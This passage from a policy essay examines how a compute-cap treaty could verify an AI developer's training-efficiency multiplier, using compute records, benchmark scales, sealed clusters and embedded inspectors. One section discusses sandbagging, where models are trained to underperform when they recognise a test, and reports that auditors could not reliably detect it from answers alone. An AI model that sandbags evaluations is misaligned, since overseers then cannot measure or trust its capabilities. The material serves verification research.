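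A tenfold tolerance is reasonable for a regulator who wants to catch companies hiding a very large run, but it is far too wide for verifying a multiplier. In the running example, the verifier would get a multiplier of 2 if its figure for *C* were ten times too high and 200 if it were ten times too low. Even the ordinary twofold disagreement gives a range of 10 to 40.

Such an error cancels when the verifier multiplies *m* by the same *C*, but not when the multiplier measured on one run is used to limit the next. Suppose the developer first trains a small model with 10²⁵ operations at a true multiplier of 20, but reports 10²⁶ operations. The verifier calculates a multiplier of 2, so under a cap of 10²⁷ on effective compute, the developer may now run 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the true multiplier, that is an effective compute of 10²⁸, ten times the cap. A developer can therefore gain by overstating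 its compute, and inspectors looking for hidden chips might not think to check for that.

### Outside records of compute

Cloud companies could provide an independent check, since many developers rent chips from them. For billing and maintenance, they already record how many chips a customer has, how long the customer uses them and how much data moves between the chips. According to the JRC report, these records give an upper bound on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used part of the time for something else. But a developer could split a run across several cloud companies. The check is weakest when the developer and the cloud company are closely tied or belong to the same group.

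Electricity use is another source of evidence. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a run of 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation would consume at most about 49 gigawatt-hours in the chips alone, with more for cooling and other equipment. The verifier could take the total from the utility's records, or install its own power sensors at the site for a continuous record that the developer could not rewrite afterwards. If the records showed a sustained heavy load over ten weeks, the developer would find it hard to claim that the site had been idle.

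But a power reading does not show what the chips were computing. A developer could exaggerate *C* by running useless calculations or counting electricity used to serve customers. The energy per operation also varies with the number format. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and switching to the smaller format typically doubles the number of operations they can perform per second. BitNet, an extreme case, is an experimental design that reduces most of the model's parameters to one bit each. Erben and colleagues calculate from published energy figures that an operation in a 30-billion-parameter BitNet model uses about 1/38 of the energy of an ordinary 16-bit operation. A verifier that did not know the format could not reliably convert electricity into operations.

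The JRC report also suggests estimating a model's training compute from its test scores, as a spot check on declarations. This check is of no use here because it requires assuming how efficient the developer is, which is what the verifier is trying to find out. A high score might come from a large training run or an efficient training method, and the verifier can't tell which from the score alone.

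### Putting models on one scale

Measuring a model's loss requires the exact probabilities it assigns to each word. Developers do not usually let outsiders see these, so a verifier might have to use test scores instead. No single test covers the whole range of model ability, because weak models score close to zero on a hard test and strong models score close to 100 per cent on an easy one.

The combined capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this. The researchers took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

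score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*c* − *d*)))

so a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

Across the three Llama families, capability rises by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). An error of δ in measured capability therefore changes the estimated multiplier by a factor of exp(δ / 0.168). To make a multiplier of 20 look like 8, a developer would have to hide about 0.15 units of capability. With both models at their high settings, GPT-5 is only 0.14 units ahead of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. If a model as capable as GPT-5 scored only as well as o3, its estimated multiplier would be less than half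 the true value.

The slope differs between the families, however. Suppose a developer's model scores 0.50 units above a reference model trained with the same compute. The multiplier is 20 with the average slope, 12 with the steepest (0.20), and 66 with the shallowest (0.12). To narrow that range, the verifier would have to train more reference models. More testing of the developer's model would not help, because the uncertainty is in the reference curve.

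The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive, uses the same idea but treats uncertainty more carefully. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI reports their average with a 90 per cent interval. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty by definition and every other interval is relative to them. The fit makes no assumption about how capability depends on compute. This suits a verifier, because such an assumption would build the answer into the measurement.

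The intervals can be wide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score of 139.6, with bounds of 134.5 and 142.7. The two anchor models are between 0.68 and 0.84 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which allows a rough conversion between the two scales. By that conversion, about four ECI points separate a multiplier of 20 from one of 8. The interval for gpt-oss-120b spans about eight points, which is a five- to eightfold range in the multiplier.

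A verifier could do better than this by running many tests itself under fixed conditions, whereas Epoch AI has to combine its own tests with results from elsewhere. It would also choose tests on which scores rise steeply with ECI. An increase in ECI from 145 to 150 raises the expected score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI from 48 to 72 per cent, but on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, only from 49 to 59. A steep test is useful only for models near its level of difficulty, so the verifier would need a series of tests of increasing difficulty. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* adds that scores scatter around the expected value by different amounts on different tests, which further limits how precisely one result can determine a model's ECI.

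The score also depends on the subject tested. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall in September 2026, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. The six-point gap between the two subjects is larger than the four-point difference that changes 20 to 8.

Another forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. A rise of five points may not be the same improvement at 130 as at 160. This would matter little for reference-model estimation if the verifier had reference models at every level, because it would only need to find one that matched the developer's model. The spacing becomes a serious problem when the verifier has to extend a straight line beyond the last reference model.

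### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

Epoch AI has used a version of the method on public models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of roughly 2- to 5-fold a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's earlier models. That range looks fairly precise, but over the five years or so between the two models it compounds to between about 40-fold and 4,000-fold, which leaves the multiplier for this one model uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

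Outsiders can partly check the claim of equal compute. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger of the two gpt-oss models and almost ten times fewer for the smaller, or a little over 210,000. At utilisations from 20 to 60 per cent, the smaller model's training used between 1.5 × 10²³ and 4.5 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the parameter-based formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, well inside that range.

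The parameter-based count can't be completed for gpt-oss-20b because the model card gives 3.6 billion active parameters but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". The model would have needed about 14.5 trillion tokens to match GPT-3's training compute, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was trained on roughly that many or half as many.

The performance figure also depends on which of gpt-oss-20b's three reasoning settings is used. These control how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and one line in its instructions selects between them. Moving from the low setting to the high one raises its score from 80.4 to 85.3 per cent on MMLU, but from 37.1 to 91.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, without tools. The weights and the training compute are the same at both settings, so a verifier who tested only mathematics would calculate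 very different multipliers depending on the setting. GPT-3 has no such setting, and it is unclear which of the three makes for a fair comparison.

### What outsiders could check about DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in 2.788 million hours of chip time, which at a rental price of $2 an hour came to about $5.6 million. It used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days. Many people doubted that a model near the frontier could cost so little. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

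The two figures are compatible. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that its figure covered the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of all the chips the company had bought. Only the final run matters for the multiplier, at least under the convention Erben and colleagues recommend, which ignores compute used for experiments that do not feed into the finished model.

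Outsiders could check that DeepSeek's figures for this run were consistent. The company published the model's weights, so anyone can confirm that about 37 billion parameters are active for each token. For the reported 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the parameter-based formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit format, so 2.788 million hours at full speed would be 10²⁵ operations. The implied utilisation is 33 per cent, which is in the normal range.

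They could not confirm the number of tokens or the hours. If DeepSeek had used twice as many of both as it reported, the two counts would have agreed just as well, and its multiplier would have looked twice as high as it was. There is no evidence that DeepSeek did this. But a developer that misreports both figures in the same proportion will pass any consistency test, and the JRC report accepts that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect this kind of fraud. To rule it out, the verifier would need records from the hardware or from someone other than the developer.

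An honest count for DeepSeek-V3 can also vary widely with the convention used. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. An inspector who used the 8-bit peak and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would get 8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2.4 times the parameter-based figure. When chips mix several formats and nobody can separate them, the JRC report recommends using the peak for the smallest format, although this may overestimate the total. That is cautious when checking a compute threshold, but it favours the developer when estimating a multiplier, since a larger *C* gives a smaller *m*.

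### No reference model at the frontier

The reference recipe would need 2 × 10²⁷ operations to match the developer's model. That is more than 50 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, whose recipe Meta described in unusual detail, so the verifier would have to extrapolate the curve from smaller models.

Extrapolation adds its own error. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B is the largest reference model, the true exponent is 0.05 and the verifier's estimate of it is 10 per cent too high or too low. Even with a perfect measurement of the developer's model, the verifier would then calculate a multiplier of 14 or 31 instead of 20. The reference recipe might also depart from its power law at large scale, and the verifier could not detect that from the smaller models.

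Training a larger reference model would help the verifier measure how far another party had exceeded the treaty's cap, but the run would itself break the cap. Even with the reference recipe, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations would be at twice the legal limit.

A narrower test avoids this problem and needs no extrapolation. The verifier could train one reference model with exactly 10²⁷ operations and compare the developer's model with it. If the developer's model is better, its effective compute is above the cap, whatever the exact multiplier. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour for each H100, the reference run would cost about $1.4 billion. The parties could share that cost, but they would also have to decide who keeps the resulting model, which would be as capable as the treaty allows. Close to the cap, the comparison would still depend on very small differences in performance.

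### When a developer wants a low score

Most concern about benchmark quality has been about inflated scores, because companies normally want their models to do well. A developer can train a model on material that resembles the test, which raises its score faster than its general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance) between 0.1 and 0.37. However, 0.12 units is enough to double a multiplier, so a bias that this study could not detect could still make the estimate too inaccurate for a treaty.

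A state that wanted to exaggerate its multiplier in a baseline year could train its model for the tests. If the reference recipe included training material that resembled the tests, the reference models would score too well, and every developer's multiplier would look lower than it was. The verifier can limit both problems by writing new tests and keeping them secret until the day of testing.

Under a cap, the developer instead gains from sandbagging. It could submit an earlier copy of the model or one with incomplete post-training. It could also train the model to do worse when it recognises a test. A 2024 study by Van der Weij and colleagues, cited in the JRC report, showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. A treaty would give developers a reason to lower scores on general tests as well, and the shortfall would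 not have to be large.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. This weakness would help a developer over the cap, whose model only has to look like one made honestly with slightly less compute. Methods that examined a model's internal activity showed more promise, but the researchers thought these needed further testing.

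Additional training worked better. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to recover the full performance of the sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less for a treaty than for a safety audit, because the treaty verifier does not have to prove intent. It can give the developer's model and the reference models the same extra training and compare the results. But it would need the developer's permission to modify a copy of the weights, which is far more intrusive than asking the model questions. The extra training would also not help if the developer handed over the wrong model.

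To guard against substitution, the verifier could anonymously buy access to the developer's public product and run the same tests on it. A developer that weakened its product to pass would lose customers. This check works only for models the developer sells, and a developer may keep its strongest model for its own research or for its government.

Testing the finished model can give stronger evidence of a violation than of compliance. A model cannot easily score above its true ability on new, secret tests, so if it clearly outperforms a reference model trained at the cap, the developer has very probably exceeded the cap. If it scores lower, the developer may have complied or may have given the verifier a weaker model.

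## Comparing the secret recipe with a public one in a sealed facility

A verifier that does not trust the model a developer hands over could measure the training recipe instead. It would run a paired test, training small models with the secret recipe and with a public reference recipe under equal conditions, then comparing how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same performance. No developer would want a rival to see its recipe, so the training would happen in a trusted cluster, a small, isolated computing facility that both sides have vetted and physically guard. Researchers have designed parts of such a facility on paper, and others have run similar comparisons on public recipes.

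### How the test would run

The reference recipe is public, so the parties could train the reference models openly, once, and use the same reference curve for every later test. The secret part would go as follows:

1. The developer brings its code, settings and training data to the cluster. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest delivering encrypted files to an isolated site by hand and the decryption keys separately.
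2. Operators use the recipe to train models of several sizes, for example with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations.
3. Software in the cluster measures each model's loss on text the verifier has kept secret, then uses the reference curve to calculate a multiplier at each size.
4. The software fits a line to the multipliers on logarithmic axes and extends it to the size of the developer's real run.
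5. The cluster releases either that final multiplier or a bare pass or fail. The parties then destroy the models and the drives.

If *m*₀ is the multiplier at the largest test size, *C*₀, the projected multiplier for a run of *C* operations is

*m*(*C*) = *m*₀ × (*C*/*C*₀)^*γ*

where *γ* is the slope of the fitted line. Suppose the developer in the running example brings its real recipe and the multiplier rises from 2.2 at 10¹⁸ operations to 5 at 10²¹. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies it by about 1.32, so *γ* is 0.12. At 10²⁶ operations the projected multiplier is 5 × 10^(5 × 0.12), or 20, and the declared 8 is false.

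A pass-or-fail result reveals less than a number, but a rival could combine several results. If the rival could choose a new threshold for each test, ten results would locate a multiplier between 1 and 1,000 to within 1 per cent. The treaty would therefore have to fix the threshold and limit the number of tests. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide stolen data in the last digits of an innocent-looking output, so if the cluster releases a number, it should round that number heavily.

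### Who guards the cluster

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work according to what each side fears. The verifier fears that the developer will tamper with the result, so it supplies, guards and operates the computers. The developer fears theft, so it controls what leaves. A guard the developer trusts manages an outer room around the equipment, blocks stray wires and radio signals, and makes sure nobody walks out with a storage device. Blocking the signals may take a large Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that stops electromagnetic waves). The developer also supervises the operators and checks that their screens show only what they should. A guard might take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues point out that developers already run this risk in their own data centres.

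If the verifier uses the same kind of chips as the developer, the developer's state may have arranged for a hidden backdoor in them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts. The converted code might run slowly, but that would not distort the multiplier, which is calculated from operations rather than running time.

Under this arrangement, a dishonest verifier could still invent a violation because it runs the machines. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, Cankaya proposes a design that would prevent this. Each side installs its own computers in the isolated environment, both sets receive identical inputs, and a result leaves only if both sets produce it. Fibre-optic splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope, give each side a copy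 of what the other receives. A machine rigged to produce a mismatch could still leak one bit of information, so Cankaya would limit the number of mismatches.

Cankaya designed this system for re-running random samples of a developer's past work, and Baker and colleagues describe trusted clusters for re-running workloads and testing finished models. A paired test would need much more computing, because each side would have to train the whole series of models. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the two sets of models would not match digit for digit, and the parties would have to decide in advance how much difference to accept.

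None of this exists yet. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the infrastructure still to be built, and wrote that problems of this kind were mostly getting little or no attention in early 2025. Harack and colleagues propose one jointly verified data centre on the developer's territory and another on neutral ground, but they know of no existing system that keeps a computation confidential while letting its owner prove exactly what it did. Interest has grown since. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a minimum product that includes an "egress-limited verification cluster", which tightly limits what data can leave.

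According to Cankaya's draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. A cluster that trains language models is vastly more complex, which is a good reason to rely on walls, guards and duplicate machines, as these designs do, rather than on a chip that both sides trust.

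### A comparison on two small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran much the same comparison publicly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. At each size, they trained a plain baseline for 50,000 steps and noted its final loss. They then added one innovation at a time and counted the steps the modified model needed to reach that loss. A step took about the same number of operations in every version, so they divided 50,000 by the count to get the "compute-equivalent gain", an efficiency multiplier with the plain model as the reference recipe.

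| Change to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode how far apart words are. Multi-query and sparse attention use fewer computing resources to relate the parts of a text to each other. When a modified model never reached the baseline's final loss, the researchers instead compared how long the two models took to reach the modified model's best loss, so a gain can be below 1.

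Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent because they helped at both sizes, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. A verifier who fitted a line through those two points would get a *γ* of about −0.84 and predict that, at 100,000 times the compute, the three changes make a model thousands of times less efficient. That can't be right, since developers of large models use these techniques or close variants. The two sizes are too close together to extrapolate from. The runs also lasted only 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000, so they favour changes that help early in training.

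Some of the published gains conflict with the paper's definition. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 and the baseline only 3.54, so sparse attention must have passed the baseline's final loss before the end of its run. Its gain should therefore be above 1, not 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem to a smaller degree. The error is minor in a research paper, but it could go unnoticed in a sealed test, where nobody outside could see the loss curves. The parties would therefore have to agree on the code that calculates the gain as carefully as on the reference recipe.

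### A timed contest with fixed rules

AlgoPerf, a competition run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, is the best example of how to compare training methods fairly. Entrants supply only the training algorithm, which covers how to adjust the parameters, set up the optimiser, select data and choose how much data to process at once. The organisers fix the model, the dataset and the hardware, which was a machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips in the first round. They time how long each entry takes to reach a target score on eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. An entry that runs out of time on a task gets no credit for it.

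To discourage entrants from tailoring an algorithm to the known tasks, the organisers also run withheld, slightly altered versions of most tasks. An entry that fails on an altered version loses its credit for the original. In one category, an entry may try five settings per task, and the organisers repeat the whole procedure five times and take the median. In the other, the algorithm gets no outside tuning, and any time it spends tuning itself counts.

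*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first round, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. The winner of the tuned category, Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28 per cent faster on average than a strong baseline. The winner without tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 8 per cent faster than its baseline. No entry reached the target on every task. These gains are far smaller than a multiplier of 8 or 20, partly because the rules did not let entrants change the architecture or bring their own data. Comparing the entries fairly also took a lot of computing time, with 350 runs and about 3,469 hours on the eight-chip machine for each tuned entry, and about 49,240 hours for the whole competition.

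*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reported a second set of results in September 2026. It tested 13 entries on newer chips, with one fixed configuration per entry, and added a ninth task, language modelling. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. An entry based on AdEMAMix, an optimiser that adds a long-term memory of past adjustments to the usual short-term one, came second. It phased in the long-term memory over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The memory therefore had almost no effect, and the entry did well as a finely tuned version of AdamW, a standard optimiser.

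A paired test could go wrong in the same way. If part of a developer's recipe took effect only late in a long run, the small models would not show its effect. The verifier could require every schedule to shrink in proportion to the run, but this would change the recipe. Another AdEMAMix entry whose schedules were shortened this way trained the language model quickly but came twelfth overall.

The rankings also depended on the target. The better version of Muon, a newer optimiser, came sixth but would have come first if the organisers had made every target 12 per cent easier. Run length matters too. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues in which Muon did best on short runs but two other optimisers overtook it on longer ones.

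### How large the test runs must be

The projected multiplier of 20 in the running example depends on a *γ* of 0.12. If the true value could be 0.05 higher or lower, the multiplier at 10²⁶ operations could be anywhere from 11 to 35. In general, an error of *δ* in the exponent changes the projection by a factor of

(*C*/*C*₀)^*δ*

and over five orders of magnitude an error of 0.05 gives 10^0.25, or about 1.8, in either direction. This comes on top of any error in *m*₀ itself.

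Even estimating *γ* to within 0.05 would be hard. It equals the ratio of the two loss curves' exponents, minus 1, so an error of about 5 per cent in either exponent is enough to shift it by 0.05. With one run at each of the four sizes, the standard error of *γ* is 0.05 if each measured multiplier has a random error of about 30 per cent. If the reference exponent is 0.05, the verifier must measure each model's reducible loss to within about 1.3 per cent to keep the multiplier error to that level. Running every size four times would halve the random error, but no number of repeats would reveal a bend in the curve beyond the largest size tested.

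Whether a factor of 1.8 matters depends on how close the developer is to the cap. In the running example, any multiplier above 10 exceeds the cap. The range from 11 to 35 starts just above 10, so the verifier would still have evidence of a violation. If the true multiplier were 15, the range would be 8 to 27, and the test could not show whether the developer had exceeded the cap.

Larger test runs require less extrapolation. The table assumes a real run of 10²⁶ operations, an error of 0.05 in the exponent, and a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

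| Largest test run (operations) | Error factor at 10²⁶ | Time for one run | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.78 | 42 minutes | $1,400 |
| 10²² | 1.58 | 7 hours | $14,000 |
| 10²³ | 1.41 | 3 days | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.26 | 29 days | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 1.12 | 290 days | $14 million |

With a largest run of 10²³ operations, the range for a true multiplier of 15 would be 10.6 to 21, entirely above the limit. If the verifier did 25 such runs, the number AlgoPerf uses for each task in its tuned category, they would occupy the cluster for ten weeks and cost $3.5 million. Major powers could afford that under a treaty. A run of 10²⁵ operations would be much less practical, because it would take most of a year and leave a fairly capable model inside the building.

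The reference models cost more to train than the secret ones. The example recipe has a multiplier of about 11 at 10²⁴ operations, so a reference run would need more than 10²⁵ operations to match it and would cost about $16 million.

### Bringing a weaker recipe

The main weakness of the paired test is that the developer chooses which recipe to submit. If it submits last year's recipe, with a multiplier of 8, the verifier can't inspect the code to see that it is out of date, because the test keeps recipes secret to protect honest developers.

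A developer could also hide its multiplier by submitting a poorly tuned version of its current recipe. In the second AlgoPerf study, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimisers. Muon's average speed score was 1.97 with the best settings for each task, but 0.93 with the best single configuration for all tasks. A developer could therefore lose a factor of two with settings that look reasonable, and making a multiplier of 20 look like 8 takes a factor of only 2.5. The verifier could have software in the cluster search for better settings, but this would multiply the number of runs.

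Worse, the developer could write code that checks the length of the run and trains badly if the run is short. Finding such a trick requires examining the code. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do open-ended checks inside a sealed facility, because operators can wipe an agent's memory afterwards, though they were unsure when agents would be reliable enough.

One defense against substitution is to make the developer commit to its recipe before training starts. The developer hands over a cryptographic fingerprint, which the files it later brings to the cluster must match. This prevents it from choosing a weaker recipe after learning how strong the model is. But the fingerprint shows only that the recipe existed when the developer committed to it, so a developer that planned to cheat from the start could commit to the weak recipe and train with the strong one.

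The other reply is to check whether the submitted recipe could have produced the real model. The software extends the recipe's own loss curve to 10²⁶ operations to predict the finished model's performance. For last year's recipe, it predicts a model equal to one trained with the reference recipe using 8 × 10²⁶ operations, while the real model performs like one trained with that recipe using 2 × 10²⁷. This 2.5-fold gap is only somewhat larger than the 1.8-fold error from extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, and measuring the finished model adds further error. Test runs up to 10²³ operations would make the mismatch easier to see. It would still not prove fraud, since the loss curve of an honestly submitted recipe may bend at large scale.

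To pass this check, a cheating developer would have to weaken the finished model as well, by the same amount. The verifier could make that harder by predicting the loss separately for code, mathematics and ordinary prose. Last year's recipe would probably fall short by different amounts on each, and the developer would have to reproduce that pattern in a model trained another way.

### Gains that small runs miss

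Some improvements would not appear in a small test even if the developer were honest. In reinforcement learning, training reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems. A small model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, so a procedure that greatly improves a large model may do nothing for a small one. The parties could apply the developer's procedure and a public one to the same mid-sized, openly published model. This would measure the value of the developer's procedure for that model, but its value for the developer's own, stronger model could be quite different.

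Proprietary data raises a different problem, because a small run uses very little of it, even if the developer is willing to load one of its most valuable assets onto a rival's machines. A run of 10²¹ operations might train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 60 billion tokens, whereas a frontier run uses trillions. If the developer's advantage is having far more good text than is publicly available, the test will miss it, because there is enough good public text for a run that small.

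Architecture can be just as hard to test. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that a mixture of experts is worth a factor of 7 to 11 in large models, but they left it out of their experiments because their models were too small. Sparse attention, which they also expect to help at scale, looked harmful at 50 million parameters and roughly neutral at 110 million. A recipe that relied on techniques like these could score below the reference recipe in a paired test at such sizes. A run well over the cap would then pass, even though the developer had brought the exact recipe it used.

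## Inspectors who see the method and report only the result

A sealed test measures only the recipe the developer submits. An inspector inside the company could look for the real recipe in its code and records, then report only whether the declared multiplier was right. The company would have to show its secrets to the inspector, though not to its rivals. Inspectors have worked on similar terms in chemical plants since the 1990s. AI companies began giving outside evaluators desks and internal access only in 2026, and no arrangement they have announced covers the efficiency multiplier.

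### How an inspector would reach a figure

The inspectors would have to work for someone other than the developer or its rivals, most likely an international body set up by the treaty. The parties could approve the staff in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can remove names from the list of inspectors, but it can't reject anyone once it knows an inspection is coming.

Much of the evidence should already exist. Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, a company wants to know how much each change to its training method helps, so it has good reason to test the change in smaller runs and keep the results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a related record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which tracks the loss of OpenAI's models, before post-training, on a fixed collection of company code kept out of their training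 data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 at a recent milestone, and that laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets.

These losses are not enough to calculate a multiplier, because they do not show how much compute each model took. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in tokens and training data also make them hard to compare between companies. An inspector inside the company could get the compute from the job logs, which record what ran on which chips and for how long. The inspector could also run the public reference models on the same code and score every model per character instead of per token.

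The inspector would also use the job logs to find the final run, and the code and settings stored with that run would show which recipe the developer had used. If the developer had shown the inspector last year's recipe instead, it would have to explain why the two did not match.

Suppose the developer in the running example compared each new recipe directly with the one before it, starting from the reference recipe, and recorded gains of 2.5, 2.5 and 3.2, which multiply to 20. If each figure could be off by 15 per cent and the errors are independent, the multiplier is between about 16 and 25. Even if all three studies overstated the gain by 15 per cent, the multiplier would be 13. The run exceeds the cap at any multiplier above 10, so the inspector could reject the declared 8 without knowing the true figure precisely.

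Real records would probably be messier. A company may have tested its changes one at a time, and multiplying those results can greatly overstate the total. Results from small studies would also need to be corrected for scale. If the records were incomplete, the inspector could ask the company to repeat a comparison under supervision, or send the recipe to a trusted cluster.

A dishonest developer could create false records. This would be difficult in a large company, because hundreds of people use the real records every day, and the false ones would have to match job logs, chip purchases and internal messages. A small state laboratory could do it more easily. A developer that expected inspectors could also stop keeping records, so a treaty would have to specify which ones to keep. Records from before the negotiations would be the most trustworthy, because nobody had a treaty-related reason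 to falsify them then.

The inspector could report a multiplier, a range, or only a verdict that the declaration was consistent with the evidence, inconsistent with it, or impossible to check. Reporting only a verdict reveals the least about the training method but leaves other states nothing to examine for themselves. The developer would need a chance to remove secrets from a draft of the report, without being able to change the verdict.

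### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done something close to this. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, and test scores for unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team also saw staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

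METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

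METR compared Anthropic with its own past and not with a public recipe, so its estimate is not a multiplier, but it suggests how a multiplier might be changing. At 1.9 times the normal pace, the 9-fold yearly rise in effective compute in Anthropic's scaling policy example would become 9^1.9, or 65-fold. If compute still grew 3-fold, efficiency would have to account for the remaining 22-fold. The ends of METR's interval give 9-fold and nearly 160-fold. METR published no such conversion, and the policy's figures are only illustrative, but the range shows how imprecisely even a well-informed inspector might know the yearly gain. Lorica reports that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

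METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

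METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. After reading both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

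An inspector can therefore see confidential efficiency data, protect it and still publish an unwelcome conclusion. A treaty would need more than this, because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and both sides wanted the project to work. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It says that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should. A rival state deciding whether to limit its own AI programme would be much less willing than a newspaper reader to do that.

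### What other evaluators can see

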